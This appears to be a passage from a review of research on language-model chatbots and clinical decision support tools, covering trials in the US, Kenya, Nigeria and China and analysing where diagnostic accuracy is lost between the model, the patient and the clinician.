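The program's lead was largest for urinary symptoms, where its advice was rated better in 40.8% of cases and the doctors' in 9.2%. For example, doctors sometimes treated repeated urinary infections without ordering a urine culture. The definition of an optimal rating was based partly on guidelines, which favours a program with guidelines built in.

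The doctors did better than the program when a patient's story changed. Some patients mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection only on the video call, or contradicted what they had typed about being short of breath, and the program had only what they had typed. It also missed the significance of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and had trouble breathing when lying down, a possible sign that the heart failure was getting worse.

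Several features of the study favour the program. The researchers left out 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, in which the program was unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department. In those visits it only suggested that the doctor consider this and withheld its other advice. The raters knew which recommendations came from the program, K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the scoring. The doctors could see the program's advice by scrolling down, and nobody knows how often they did, so the comparison is not between independent opinions. The study did not follow the patients to find out who recovered.

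Still, withholding advice in uncertain cases is a sensible design. A public chatbot could refer users to a clinician in such cases, but at Cedars-Sinai every patient saw one afterward anyway.

### Randomised trials and routine services

Tao and colleagues' randomised trial in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026, has the comparison group that the AMIE study lacks. Before seeing a specialist, patients talked to a language-model chatbot that took their history. According to Brodeur and colleagues, this made consultations more efficient and improved perceived coordination of care. These gains are useful for a crowded hospital, but neither outcome measures whether the specialists diagnosed patients more accurately.

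Other developers have also supervised their chatbots closely. Physicians must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot on Alan Health's health advice line, within 15 minutes. In a randomised trial of Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, staff monitored every response and contacted patients if one was inappropriate or raised an immediate safety concern. Brodeur and colleagues cite both studies as reporting low rates of safety interventions. As with AMIE, these rates apply to the chatbot and its supervisors together.

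Hospitals already use such systems in routine care. KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* describes Care Connect, a service from Mass General Brigham, the largest hospital chain in Massachusetts. A patient chats with an AI tool, which sends a doctor a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan before a video visit. Twelve doctors work with the tool, and patients can get help at any hour.

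One patient, Tammy MacDonald, had called ten practices near her home without finding a doctor who would take her. She got an appointment through Care Connect within a day or two. Patients like her may otherwise wait up to two years, so even an imperfect service can be an improvement. But Care Connect also accepts mild to moderate mental-health concerns, which the AMIE researchers had excluded. When MacDonald used it to book an appointment for travel vaccinations, she dealt only with the chatbot before going to the travel clinic.

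## Clinicians working with a model, from test cases to patient outcomes

In the AMIE study, a chatbot questioned patients and a clinician read its report. Other systems leave the conversation to the clinician and comment on the clinician's reasoning or notes. Both are decision support, because the clinician still makes the decision. Trials on written cases show that we can't assume clinicians will do at least as well with a model as without one, even though they can ignore bad advice.

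### Doctors with a model on test cases

Goh and colleagues ran the best-known of these trials, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose vignettes with either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, 26 of the doctors were fully qualified and 24 were residents, and each had an hour for up to six cases. Graders scored each doctor's diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

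*Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, reports that doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its estimated lead over doctors without it was 16 points (confidence interval 2 to 30), though this was a secondary comparison.

Lay users in the Oxford experiment also did worse than the model alone, but they had to describe the illness themselves. These doctors had the complete case in writing, so missing information probably explains less of their shortfall. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed the model's correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. The scoring may also have favoured the model's longer answers, since doctors had only about ten minutes per case.

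In a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do for the patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the gain may come from the extra time. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

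*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve the collaboration by instructing a version of GPT-4 to work with the doctor on the diagnosis, as either a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium*, both arrangements beat conventional resources, but again neither was clearly better than the model alone.

Trials of this size can only detect large differences. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) shows the calculation for a Chinese trial of doctors from three specialties. Its planners expected scores to vary with a standard deviation of 24 points and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference. The number of doctors needed in each group is

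n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 24² ÷ 16² ≈ 35

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a 4-point difference would take about 565 doctors per group, 16 times as many as a 16-point difference would. With 50 doctors in total, Goh's trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Doctors working without any AI are also becoming a less realistic comparison group. In an April 2026 trial, Wu and colleagues had 101 attending physicians each solve two cases without AI tools, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial clinical AI.

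### When the advice is wrong

A model can also make a clinician's decisions worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the level reached without advice. The tendency to defer to a machine is called automation bias. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check.

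Showing clinicians a model's reasoning doesn't reliably help them. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when accompanied by visual explanations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result for language models. Physicians first answered alone, then saw the model's output, then its full reasoning. When the output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not improve them. The estimated effect is very large, but too imprecise to establish its size (odds ratio 46, interval 6 to over 5,000). The physicians tended to rate the biased outputs as neutral or poor, so noticing that an answer is weak may not be enough to correct one's own.

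An invented example shows how an average can hide this problem. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time alone, 90% when the model gives them the correct diagnosis and 40% when it gives them a wrong one. If the model is right in a share a of cases, their accuracy with it is

0.9a + 0.4(1 − a)

This equals 70% when a is 60%, so a model that is right less often than that does harm. A model that is right on 85% of typical cases and 30% of atypical ones would raise doctors' accuracy to 82.5% on the first group and cut it to 55% on the second. If one case in ten is atypical, overall accuracy still rises to about 80%. (The example assumes that doctors alone do equally well on both groups.)

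Doctors may gain more from a model if they first receive training in AI literacy or follow a structured way of working with it, according to recent work cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026). That paper's own experiment, in which a voice-based assistant made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning a simulated patient, also found a sign of overreliance. Another 2026 paper has both the benefit and the overreliance in its title, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

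### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and a year of supervised practice and works without a doctor in the room. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one of these officers, Vyonne Njeri, describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

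The box came from AI Consult, a program inside the clinics' electronic medical record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how it works:

1. The officer finishes typing in an important field (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to the next one.
2. The program sends the record so far to GPT-4o, along with summaries of clinical guidelines, facts about the clinic, and examples of minor and serious problems.
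3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, though the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. Officers had to click a button to get advice from the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. In a later test, the program gave its advice when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The developers also made the program more lenient about incomplete histories, because people learn to ignore red alerts when they see too many.

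AI Consult receives only what the officer types. It could respond to the boy's heart rate because somebody had measured and entered it, but it could not detect the whoosh.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the program ran but its alerts stayed hidden. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their flow chart add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool, and scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

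Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the main period, from March onwards. The published numbers of visits needed to avert one error can be converted into rough absolute rates. By the panel's standard, about 29% of visits with AI Consult contained a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% contained a treatment error, compared with 57%.

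When two physicians scored the same visit, they agreed poorly on whether it contained a treatment error, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.22. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups, so it is unlikely to have created this one.

A bigger worry is that the raters saw only the notes, so an officer who asked about vomiting but didn't write down the answer looked the same as one who never asked. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. History-taking improved the most, with 32% fewer errors, but some of that may be better record-keeping. Wrong prescriptions also became less common, which is harder to explain by longer notes alone.

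With the software alone, treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, which could be chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers, and showed each officer how often they finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. The share of visits that ended this way fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the group with hidden alerts. The first check of a visit also came up red less often over time, so the officers seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the software pointed them out.

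In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients who had seen an officer with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. The callers reached fewer than 40% of patients. Officers spent a median of 16 minutes on visits with AI Consult and 13 minutes on visits without it. OpenAI paid for this study of its own model and took part in the analysis.

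Two deaths show what the tool might prevent. In the group whose officers could not see the alerts, a young adult with chest pain died after the program had raised several red ones. In the other group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died although AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen. Red alerts did not display reliably that early in the rollout, so nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

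### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, funded by the Gates Foundation, in the same clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival.

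The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harms such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Staff telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which officers had the tool. Two physicians from a panel of six then reviewed each reported problem.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI Consult (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Michigan Public's "23% decrease" in treatment failures comes from this adjusted ratio, not the raw rates.

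The two results can differ in direction because the AI and control groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 in the AI group and 585 in the control group. In an invented example, clinic A has a failure rate of 1% and clinic B, which sees sicker people, has a rate of 4%. AI Consult cuts both rates by a fifth, to 0.8% and 3.2%.

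| | Patients at A | Patients at B | Failures | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI Consult | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 + 96 = 104 | 2.6% |
| Without | 3,000 | 1,000 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 1.75% |

The tool helps at both clinics but still looks harmful overall. Comparing officers within the same clinic is fairer, so the adjusted figure deserves more weight. But it is weak evidence of benefit, because the result changes direction with the adjustment and the interval includes the possibility of no effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

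The notes did improve. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and with AI Consult the odds that it found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, and the AI group spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics.

University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as better decisions. The evidence only partly supports that description, because the researchers also checked specific decisions and found no clear improvement. Officers with and without the tool prescribed antibiotics to similar shares of feverish patients (76% and 79%). They also had similar rates of diagnosing high blood pressure, treating it, and wrongly prescribing malaria drugs. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but the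 high blood pressure comparison included more than 5,000.

### How small a difference the trial could detect

The planners expected treatment to fail for 2% of control patients and designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%. With n patients in each group and failure rates p₁ and p₂, a trial has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is at least

p₁ − p₂ = 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

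The 2.8 is the 1.96 + 0.84 from the doctors' trials. The formula assumes that patients are independent of one another, which these were not. If an officer tends to miss pneumonia, all of that officer's patients are at risk, so 90 patients of one officer tell researchers less than 90 patients of 90 officers. To allow for this, they divide n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here, m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how alike one officer's patients are in their outcomes. The planners assumed a design effect of 1.5. With about 91 patients per officer, that corresponds to a ρ of only 0.006. The calculation then goes as follows:

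- Each group had about 4,670 patients, which count as 4,670 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3,110 independent ones.
- With p₁ at 2%, the formula gives a p₂ of about 1.1%.

The trial could therefore reliably detect a fall of about 0.9 percentage points or more, which would mean preventing more than two in five treatment failures. Without the allowance for clustering, this figure would be 0.7 points. The allowance was reasonable, since the width of the published confidence interval implies a design effect of about 1.4. The smallest rise the trial could reliably detect was from 2% to about 3.1%, so it gives limited reassurance about harm.

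In the 2025 study, AI Consult prevented 12.7% of treatment errors. If such errors caused every treatment failure and AI Consult prevented the same share of failures, the failure rate would drop from 2% to about 1.75%. That drop is less than a third of the smallest one the trial could detect. With the same design effect, detecting it would take about 139,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, gave Michigan Public the same number for a trial that could detect a meaningful difference.

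The real effect could be larger than this if the tool mainly catches the most dangerous errors, or smaller because many failures have nothing to do with the officer's decisions. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on hospitalisation or death, which happened to 0.4% of control patients and 0.3% of the others.

### How notes can improve without patients getting better

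The low event rate is enough to explain how notes could improve without a detectable change in the failure rate. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. There are also reasons why an improvement in care might never show up in this outcome.

Many of the patients would have recovered anyway, as Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's announcement. Without the yellow box, Njeri's patient would probably have gone home, got over his cold and been counted as a success, with his heart defect undiscovered. Two weeks is also a short time in which to see a benefit, because better treatment of high blood pressure can take years to prevent a stroke.

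Patients also judge care differently from doctors. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Someone who goes home with an unnecessary antibiotic may feel well looked after, so outcomes based on return visits or complaints can fail to show better prescribing, or even make it look like worse care.

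Finally, officers often did not do what the program recommended. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4%. If the panel is right, more coaching might yield a larger effect, though the panel again relied on records and did not see the patients.

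### Checking the plan against the patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this limitation by having a second clinician examine every patient. Their study covered 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who drafted a care plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker revised it.

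The patient then saw a physician, who made a new assessment and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the physician rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms. The physicians never used the model's advice to treat anyone, so the study can compare plans but cannot show effects on health.

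After seeing the model's advice, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. They said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians, however, mostly saw no improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the first drafts, and revision lowered this share by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The share of plans lacking a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Missing and incorrect diagnoses were as common as before.

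The model's advice had mixed effects on laboratory testing. After seeing it, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, a sensible reduction in the dry season. They also dropped one that would have been positive, after a health worker misapplied the advice. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, but only one of each came back positive. Of the 49 patients whose blood tests indicated anaemia, health workers had planned to test four before the advice and five after it.

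The physicians had also ordered the anaemia test for only four of the 49. Being closer to the physician's plan is therefore a reasonable sign of quality, but it doesn't prove that a plan is right.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Three academic doctors also read the records of 59 of the patients, with two doctors reviewing each patient. They had the physician's note, all the test results and both versions of the plan, but had never met the patients. Like the physicians, they rated both plans without being told which was which.

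| Judgement on the same 59 patients | Academic reviewers: first draft | Change after advice | Physicians who saw the patient: first draft | Change after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | 63% | −16 points | 93% | −4 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% | −13 points | 91% | −5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8 points | 47% | −7 points |

The changes in the academic reviewers' ratings are all statistically significant, but none of the changes in the physicians' ratings are. The two groups disagreed most about which plan was better overall. The academics rated the revised plan less harmful 25 percentage points more often than they did the first draft, while the physicians slightly favoured the first draft. The two groups' estimated improvements in long-term harm were almost the same size. The physicians' starting figures are high partly because the researchers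 picked patients whose first draft the physician had rated very harmful, or whose two plans the physician had rated very differently.

Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Their prompt told the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. The model often raised it anyway, and in their published example, it is the first item of advice for a woman with a painful joint. The academics gave the model more credit for this than the physicians did.

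Either group could be right, and the three laboratory tests can't show which. The academics had more training and may have better understood the damage that untreated high blood pressure does over decades. The physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that someone who came about a sore leg would keep taking tablets for years.

A model commenting on a health worker's record and a reviewer reading that record both tend to favour a plan that fits it, but the physician could see whether the record fitted the patient. This is a reason to be cautious about the improvements at Penda, where physicians rated only the notes. But the Nigerian academics had the physician's note, so missing information cannot explain all of their enthusiasm.

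To find out why the advice helped so little, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. The model had made 3.8 recommendations for change per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they hardly filtered the advice at all. (These two percentages follow from the published averages.)

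The researchers then replaced the health worker's account of the patient's symptoms with the physician's and asked the model for new advice. Its recommendations about laboratory tests improved, which suggests that incomplete history-taking had been part of the problem. But the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

### Recent trials compared

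The table compares these studies with two other randomised trials. Tao and colleagues tested a history-taking chatbot in China. In a Japanese pilot cited by Agweyu and colleagues, a language model drafted notes for clinicians to check.

| Trial | Setting | Model | Compared with | Process result | Patient result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2025) | 92 doctors, 5 written cases | GPT-4 | Usual resources | 6.5 points higher, about 2 minutes slower per case | No real patients |
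| *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) | Written cases | Customised GPT-4 | Usual resources | Better diagnostic reasoning | No real patients |
| Korom and colleagues (2025) | 15 clinics, Kenya | GPT-4o | Same record system, alerts hidden | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors in notes | No significant difference |
| Agweyu and colleagues (2026) | 16 clinics, Kenya | GPT-4o | Same record system without the tool | Better notes, similar prescribing | Treatment failure 2.2% against 2.0%, not significant |
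| Abaluck and colleagues (2026) | 2 clinics, Nigeria | Language model commenting on drafts | Same health worker's first draft | Academics saw improvement, on-site physicians little or none | Not tested, since physicians treated everyone |
| Tao and colleagues (2026) | Specialist visits, China | History-taking chatbot | Visits without the chatbot | More efficient consultations | Better perceived coordination of care |
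| Japanese pilot (2025) | Clinical documentation | Model drafts, clinician checks | Notes by clinicians alone | Better notes, accuracy maintained | Trial measured time and quality of notes |

Only the two Kenyan studies compared whether patients got better, and both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model might give better advice, but treatment failures would be no more common, so an improvement would be just as hard to detect in a trial of the same size.

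A second examination like the one in Kano is a cheaper way to test decisions. Errors were so common there that a few hundred patients were enough to estimate the change in the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. A second examination can't replace a trial of patient outcomes, but a developer could use one to find out whether a tool improves care or mainly improves the notes before anyone pays for a trial with 139,000 patients.

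## How much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the conversation

The young man with the sudden headache reaches the right answer only if he mentions that the pain came on suddenly, the chatbot names a haemorrhage, and he accepts that answer instead of settling on migraine. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to the same wrong decision, so the final score alone can't show which step failed. The Oxford experiment, in which lay users acted out scripted illnesses, also recorded some of what happened at these steps.

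### The chain

The chance of a right final answer can be written as a product:

P(right) = c × m × a

Here, c is the chance that the user conveys the facts, m is the chance that the model names the right answer once it has them, and a is the chance that the user adopts the answer.

The table shows Bean and colleagues' results averaged over the three chatbots. For users, it uses the published upper limits, 34.5% and 44.2%, as if they were the actual rates.

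| | Conditions | Points lost | Dispositions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full scenario | 94.9% | 5.1 | 56.3% | 43.7 |
| Model talking to a user | 68.6% | 26.3 | Not scored | – |
| User's final answer | 34.5% | 34.1 | 44.2% | 12.1 |

When users tried to name the condition, they fell about 65 points short of a perfect score, and the model alone accounts for about 5 of those points. When they chose a disposition, they fell about 56 points short, and the model alone accounts for about 44. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the conversation in naming the illness, but from the model in deciding where to go. One likely reason is that any condition on the doctors' pooled list counted as correct, whereas only one of the five dispositions did.

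If a model names a relevant condition only when it has all the facts, c is 68.6 ÷ 94.9, or 72%, and a is 34.5 ÷ 68.6, or 50%. The 30 transcripts that the researchers read give a rough check on c. The first message contained enough information in 14 of them, and the user added symptoms later in 7 more, so at most 21 users (70%) conveyed what the model needed. The close match is partly luck, because a model can sometimes guess a condition such as gallstones from an incomplete description.

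Multiplying the links shows what repairing just one of them would achieve for conditions:

- A perfect model with the same users: 0.72 × 1 × 0.50 = 36%
- Users who convey everything: 1 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 48%
- Users who adopt every right suggestion: 0.72 × 0.95 × 1 = 69%

Giving the model more medical knowledge would add about two percentage points. Users who conveyed everything would only match the control group, which named a relevant condition about 47% of the time without a chatbot.

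### What the sum leaves out

A right final answer may come from the user. Allowing for this gives

P(right) = s × a + (1 − s) × r

where s is the chance that the model mentions the right answer during the conversation, a is the chance that the user is right when it does, and r is the chance that the user is right when it doesn't. With r at zero, a is 50% for conditions, as before. If users did as well as the control group whenever the chatbot missed the condition, a falls to 29%. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

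This matters more for dispositions, because chatbot users chose them about as well as the control group did, as we would expect if they had ignored the chatbots' advice. In that case a perfect model would not have improved their score, although the table attributes 44 of the 56 missing points to the model. Suppose instead that users were right one time in five after wrong advice, and that the chatbots' advice in conversation was as good as their answers to the full scenarios. Users would then have been right 63% of the time after good advice, so a perfect model would have raised their score from 44% to 63%, a gain of 19 points rather than 44.

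Command R+ had the lowest score on the full scenarios (90.8%) but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with users (73.2%). That lead could be due to chance, but its score fell only 18 percentage points between the two tests, compared with 29 for GPT-4o and 32 for Llama 3. So a model that does slightly worse with all the facts may do better with the facts that users give it. Command R+'s users did not benefit, though, and they were less confident than the control group about how urgent their case was.

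Srirag and colleagues found a similar reversal in emergency triage. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed best with the recorded urgency ratings when the models read the whole record, but a Gemma model from Google agreed best at every point when they received the facts through a conversation.

Another way to divide the loss is to replace the human user with a model. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. So about 34 of the 60 percentage points lost after the model-alone test were lost even without a person who might forget a symptom or skim the reply. The other 26 were lost only with real users. For dispositions, the simulated patients did about as well as the models alone, so the whole 12-point loss appeared only with real people. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4o knows more medicine than most patients.

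Part of the loss at the adoption stage may come from users naming only 1.33 conditions per conversation, when the chatbots mentioned 2.21. Someone who shortened the list at random would keep any one condition about 60% of the time, which would bring 68.6% down to about 41%. That would explain roughly 27 of the 34 points lost between the conversation and the final answer.

### The case that the models are brittle

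Models can fail even when the user makes no mistake. They lose accuracy when an examiner changes one option in a familiar question, and they change their advice when a patient's message contains stray spaces. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two users who sent nearly identical messages. Bean and colleagues identify user interactions as the main challenge in their paper, but in their web summary they emphasise that chatbots give "inaccurate and inconsistent answers".

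Sivanathan and colleagues make the most direct case against the models. In their example, a 41-year-old woman tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds while she was lifting a suitcase, and the tool doesn't ask. It lists haemorrhage as a possibility but recommends routine follow-up. They argue that the model has the knowledge but that its training doesn't reward seeking the missing fact.

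A study of 1,000 simulated headache consultations varied how much of the patient's history the model received, from all of it to 20%. As the history became less complete, the share of cases in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses didn't get any longer. With a complete history, similar models identified the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. Users who leave things out contribute to the error, but a model that rarely recognises when it has too little information gives them little sign that anything is missing.

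Models also fail after they have gathered enough facts. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) groups 943 failed consultations from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash by cause. In 40%, the model had enough evidence but hedged or recommended general tests, and in 13% it settled for a broad label when the case supported a more specific diagnosis. In 30%, it never asked the few decisive questions, such as whether someone with suspected heart failure gets breathless lying down. In this sample, then, models failed to use the facts more often than they failed to obtain them. The proportions were nearly the same for all three models, although the stronger ones made fewer errors overall. Newer models may show different proportions.

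*BayesBench* (2026) tests how models update their judgements as evidence arrives over several turns. In one task, with 1,390 cases at four levels of urgency, models inferred how the patient tended to report symptoms but didn't reliably use this to adjust the urgency, as a nurse might for a caller who plays down symptoms. In another task, about social judgement, models favoured the user more when taking part in the conversation than when only observing the same evidence. If this also happens in medical conversations, taking part could distort a model's judgement even when the user conveys every fact.

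### The case that the conversation fails

The main evidence that the gap comes from the conversation is how well models do with the full facts. Hua and colleagues use "preformulation gap" to mean the distance between a patient's vague first message and a problem a clinician could act on. The models they tested recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the decisive fact, and corrected the patient's unsafe plans in 8 of 9 cases without any special instruction. In the ninth, the patient typed "im foing to drink and sleep", and the model took "drink" to mean water and recommended small sips.

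The other evidence is that systems built to ask questions do well. AMIE did well with clinic patients, and in the Fitbit study by Breda and colleagues, the chatbots that interviewed users beat the one that let users lead. The chatbots all ran on Gemini and the study assigned users to them at random, so the difference comes from the prompting.

That experiment gives evidence for blaming both the conversation and the model. The extra facts came from the users, so they had been lost in the conversation. But the researchers recovered them by changing only the chatbot's behaviour, so the user-led chatbot could have asked for them too.

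### Whose job it is to ask

Whether a missing fact counts as the user's failure or the model's depends on what we expect an adviser to do. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Ranji attributes the Oxford loss partly to human factors, such as incomplete messages and misread replies, and partly to model factors, such as fixating on a single term or giving inconsistent answers. Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, also calls working out a diagnosis from incomplete information a core clinical skill. By that standard, some of the incomplete messages count as model failures. Bean and colleagues likewise expect chatbots for patients to need doctors' interviewing skills.

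The model's share of the gap depends heavily on what it is held responsible for. If it only has to answer the full scenario, it accounts for 5 of the 65 missing points on conditions. If it also has to obtain the facts, its share rises to 31. If it also has to explain its answer so that the user can pick out the right condition, its share is all 65. All three figures are arithmetically correct, but the last standard is too harsh, since no doctor gets every patient to understand and accept a diagnosis.

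It is more useful to assign each loss to whoever can most easily prevent it. With one change, developers can make a chatbot ask every user about regular medicines, whereas teaching millions of patients to mention them would be slow. It is harder to design a chatbot that helps users who withhold symptoms to test it, as one Oxford participant did.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that some of the loss may also come from how the models are tested. Their replication of the ChatGPT Health test showed that the test format can greatly change the under-triage rate for the same emergencies. They call the exam-style prompts "behaviorally active instruments" and recommend that safety claims report how much the results depend on wording, answer format and scoring.

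This objection applies unevenly to the Oxford figures. Users chose dispositions from fixed options, so nobody had to interpret free text, and the program that matched conditions rarely made mistakes. Measurement error is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in performance from model to user, apart from the effect of shorter lists. But the models working alone also had to pick from the five dispositions. If that format lowered their scores, some of the 44 points attributed to the models come from the test format.

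### Interventions compared by the link they change

Most experiments have tested a change meant to improve one link. Some of these changes affect more than one link, so the table labels each change by the link it affects first.

| Link | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conveying | Chatbot interviews the user before giving a diagnosis | Chatbot's diagnoses 27.6% more accurate |
| Conveying | Chatbot's questions in a column of their own | Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns instead of 3.3 |
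| Conveying | Short instruction to ask before advising | Early home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 first replies to none |
| Naming | Short instruction to be clear about the next action | Right action in 46–64% of steps, up from 33–52% |
| Naming | Planning, reasoning modes or majority votes | Most models did worse |
| Adopting | Ready-made advice from Ada | Users' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% |
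| Adopting | Ready-made advice from ChatGPT | No improvement |

Only the last two rows, from the German experiment by Kopka and colleagues, measure what users decided.

Making a model ask more questions is not enough. Sivanathan and colleagues cite evidence that prompting a model to gather more history can lower its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%. They credit the Fitbit chatbots' success to a systematic interview before the diagnosis. They add that a system that always asks the single most informative question can still choose badly, because sometimes only a combination of questions is decisive. For example, a swollen calf and a long car ride may each be harmless but together suggest a clot.

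Instructions also improve some behaviours much more than others. In the preformulation study, a short instruction led the models to write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician in 10 of 12 conversations, up from none. But in reply to the first message about vomiting, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines, and none asked specifically about diabetes. In CARE-Bench, the triage test in which asking for more information can be the right answer, Hua and colleagues found that the instruction raised the share of the models' requests that matched the reference answer from 33.7% to 71.7%. Yet the models still asked in only a third of the cases where they should have.

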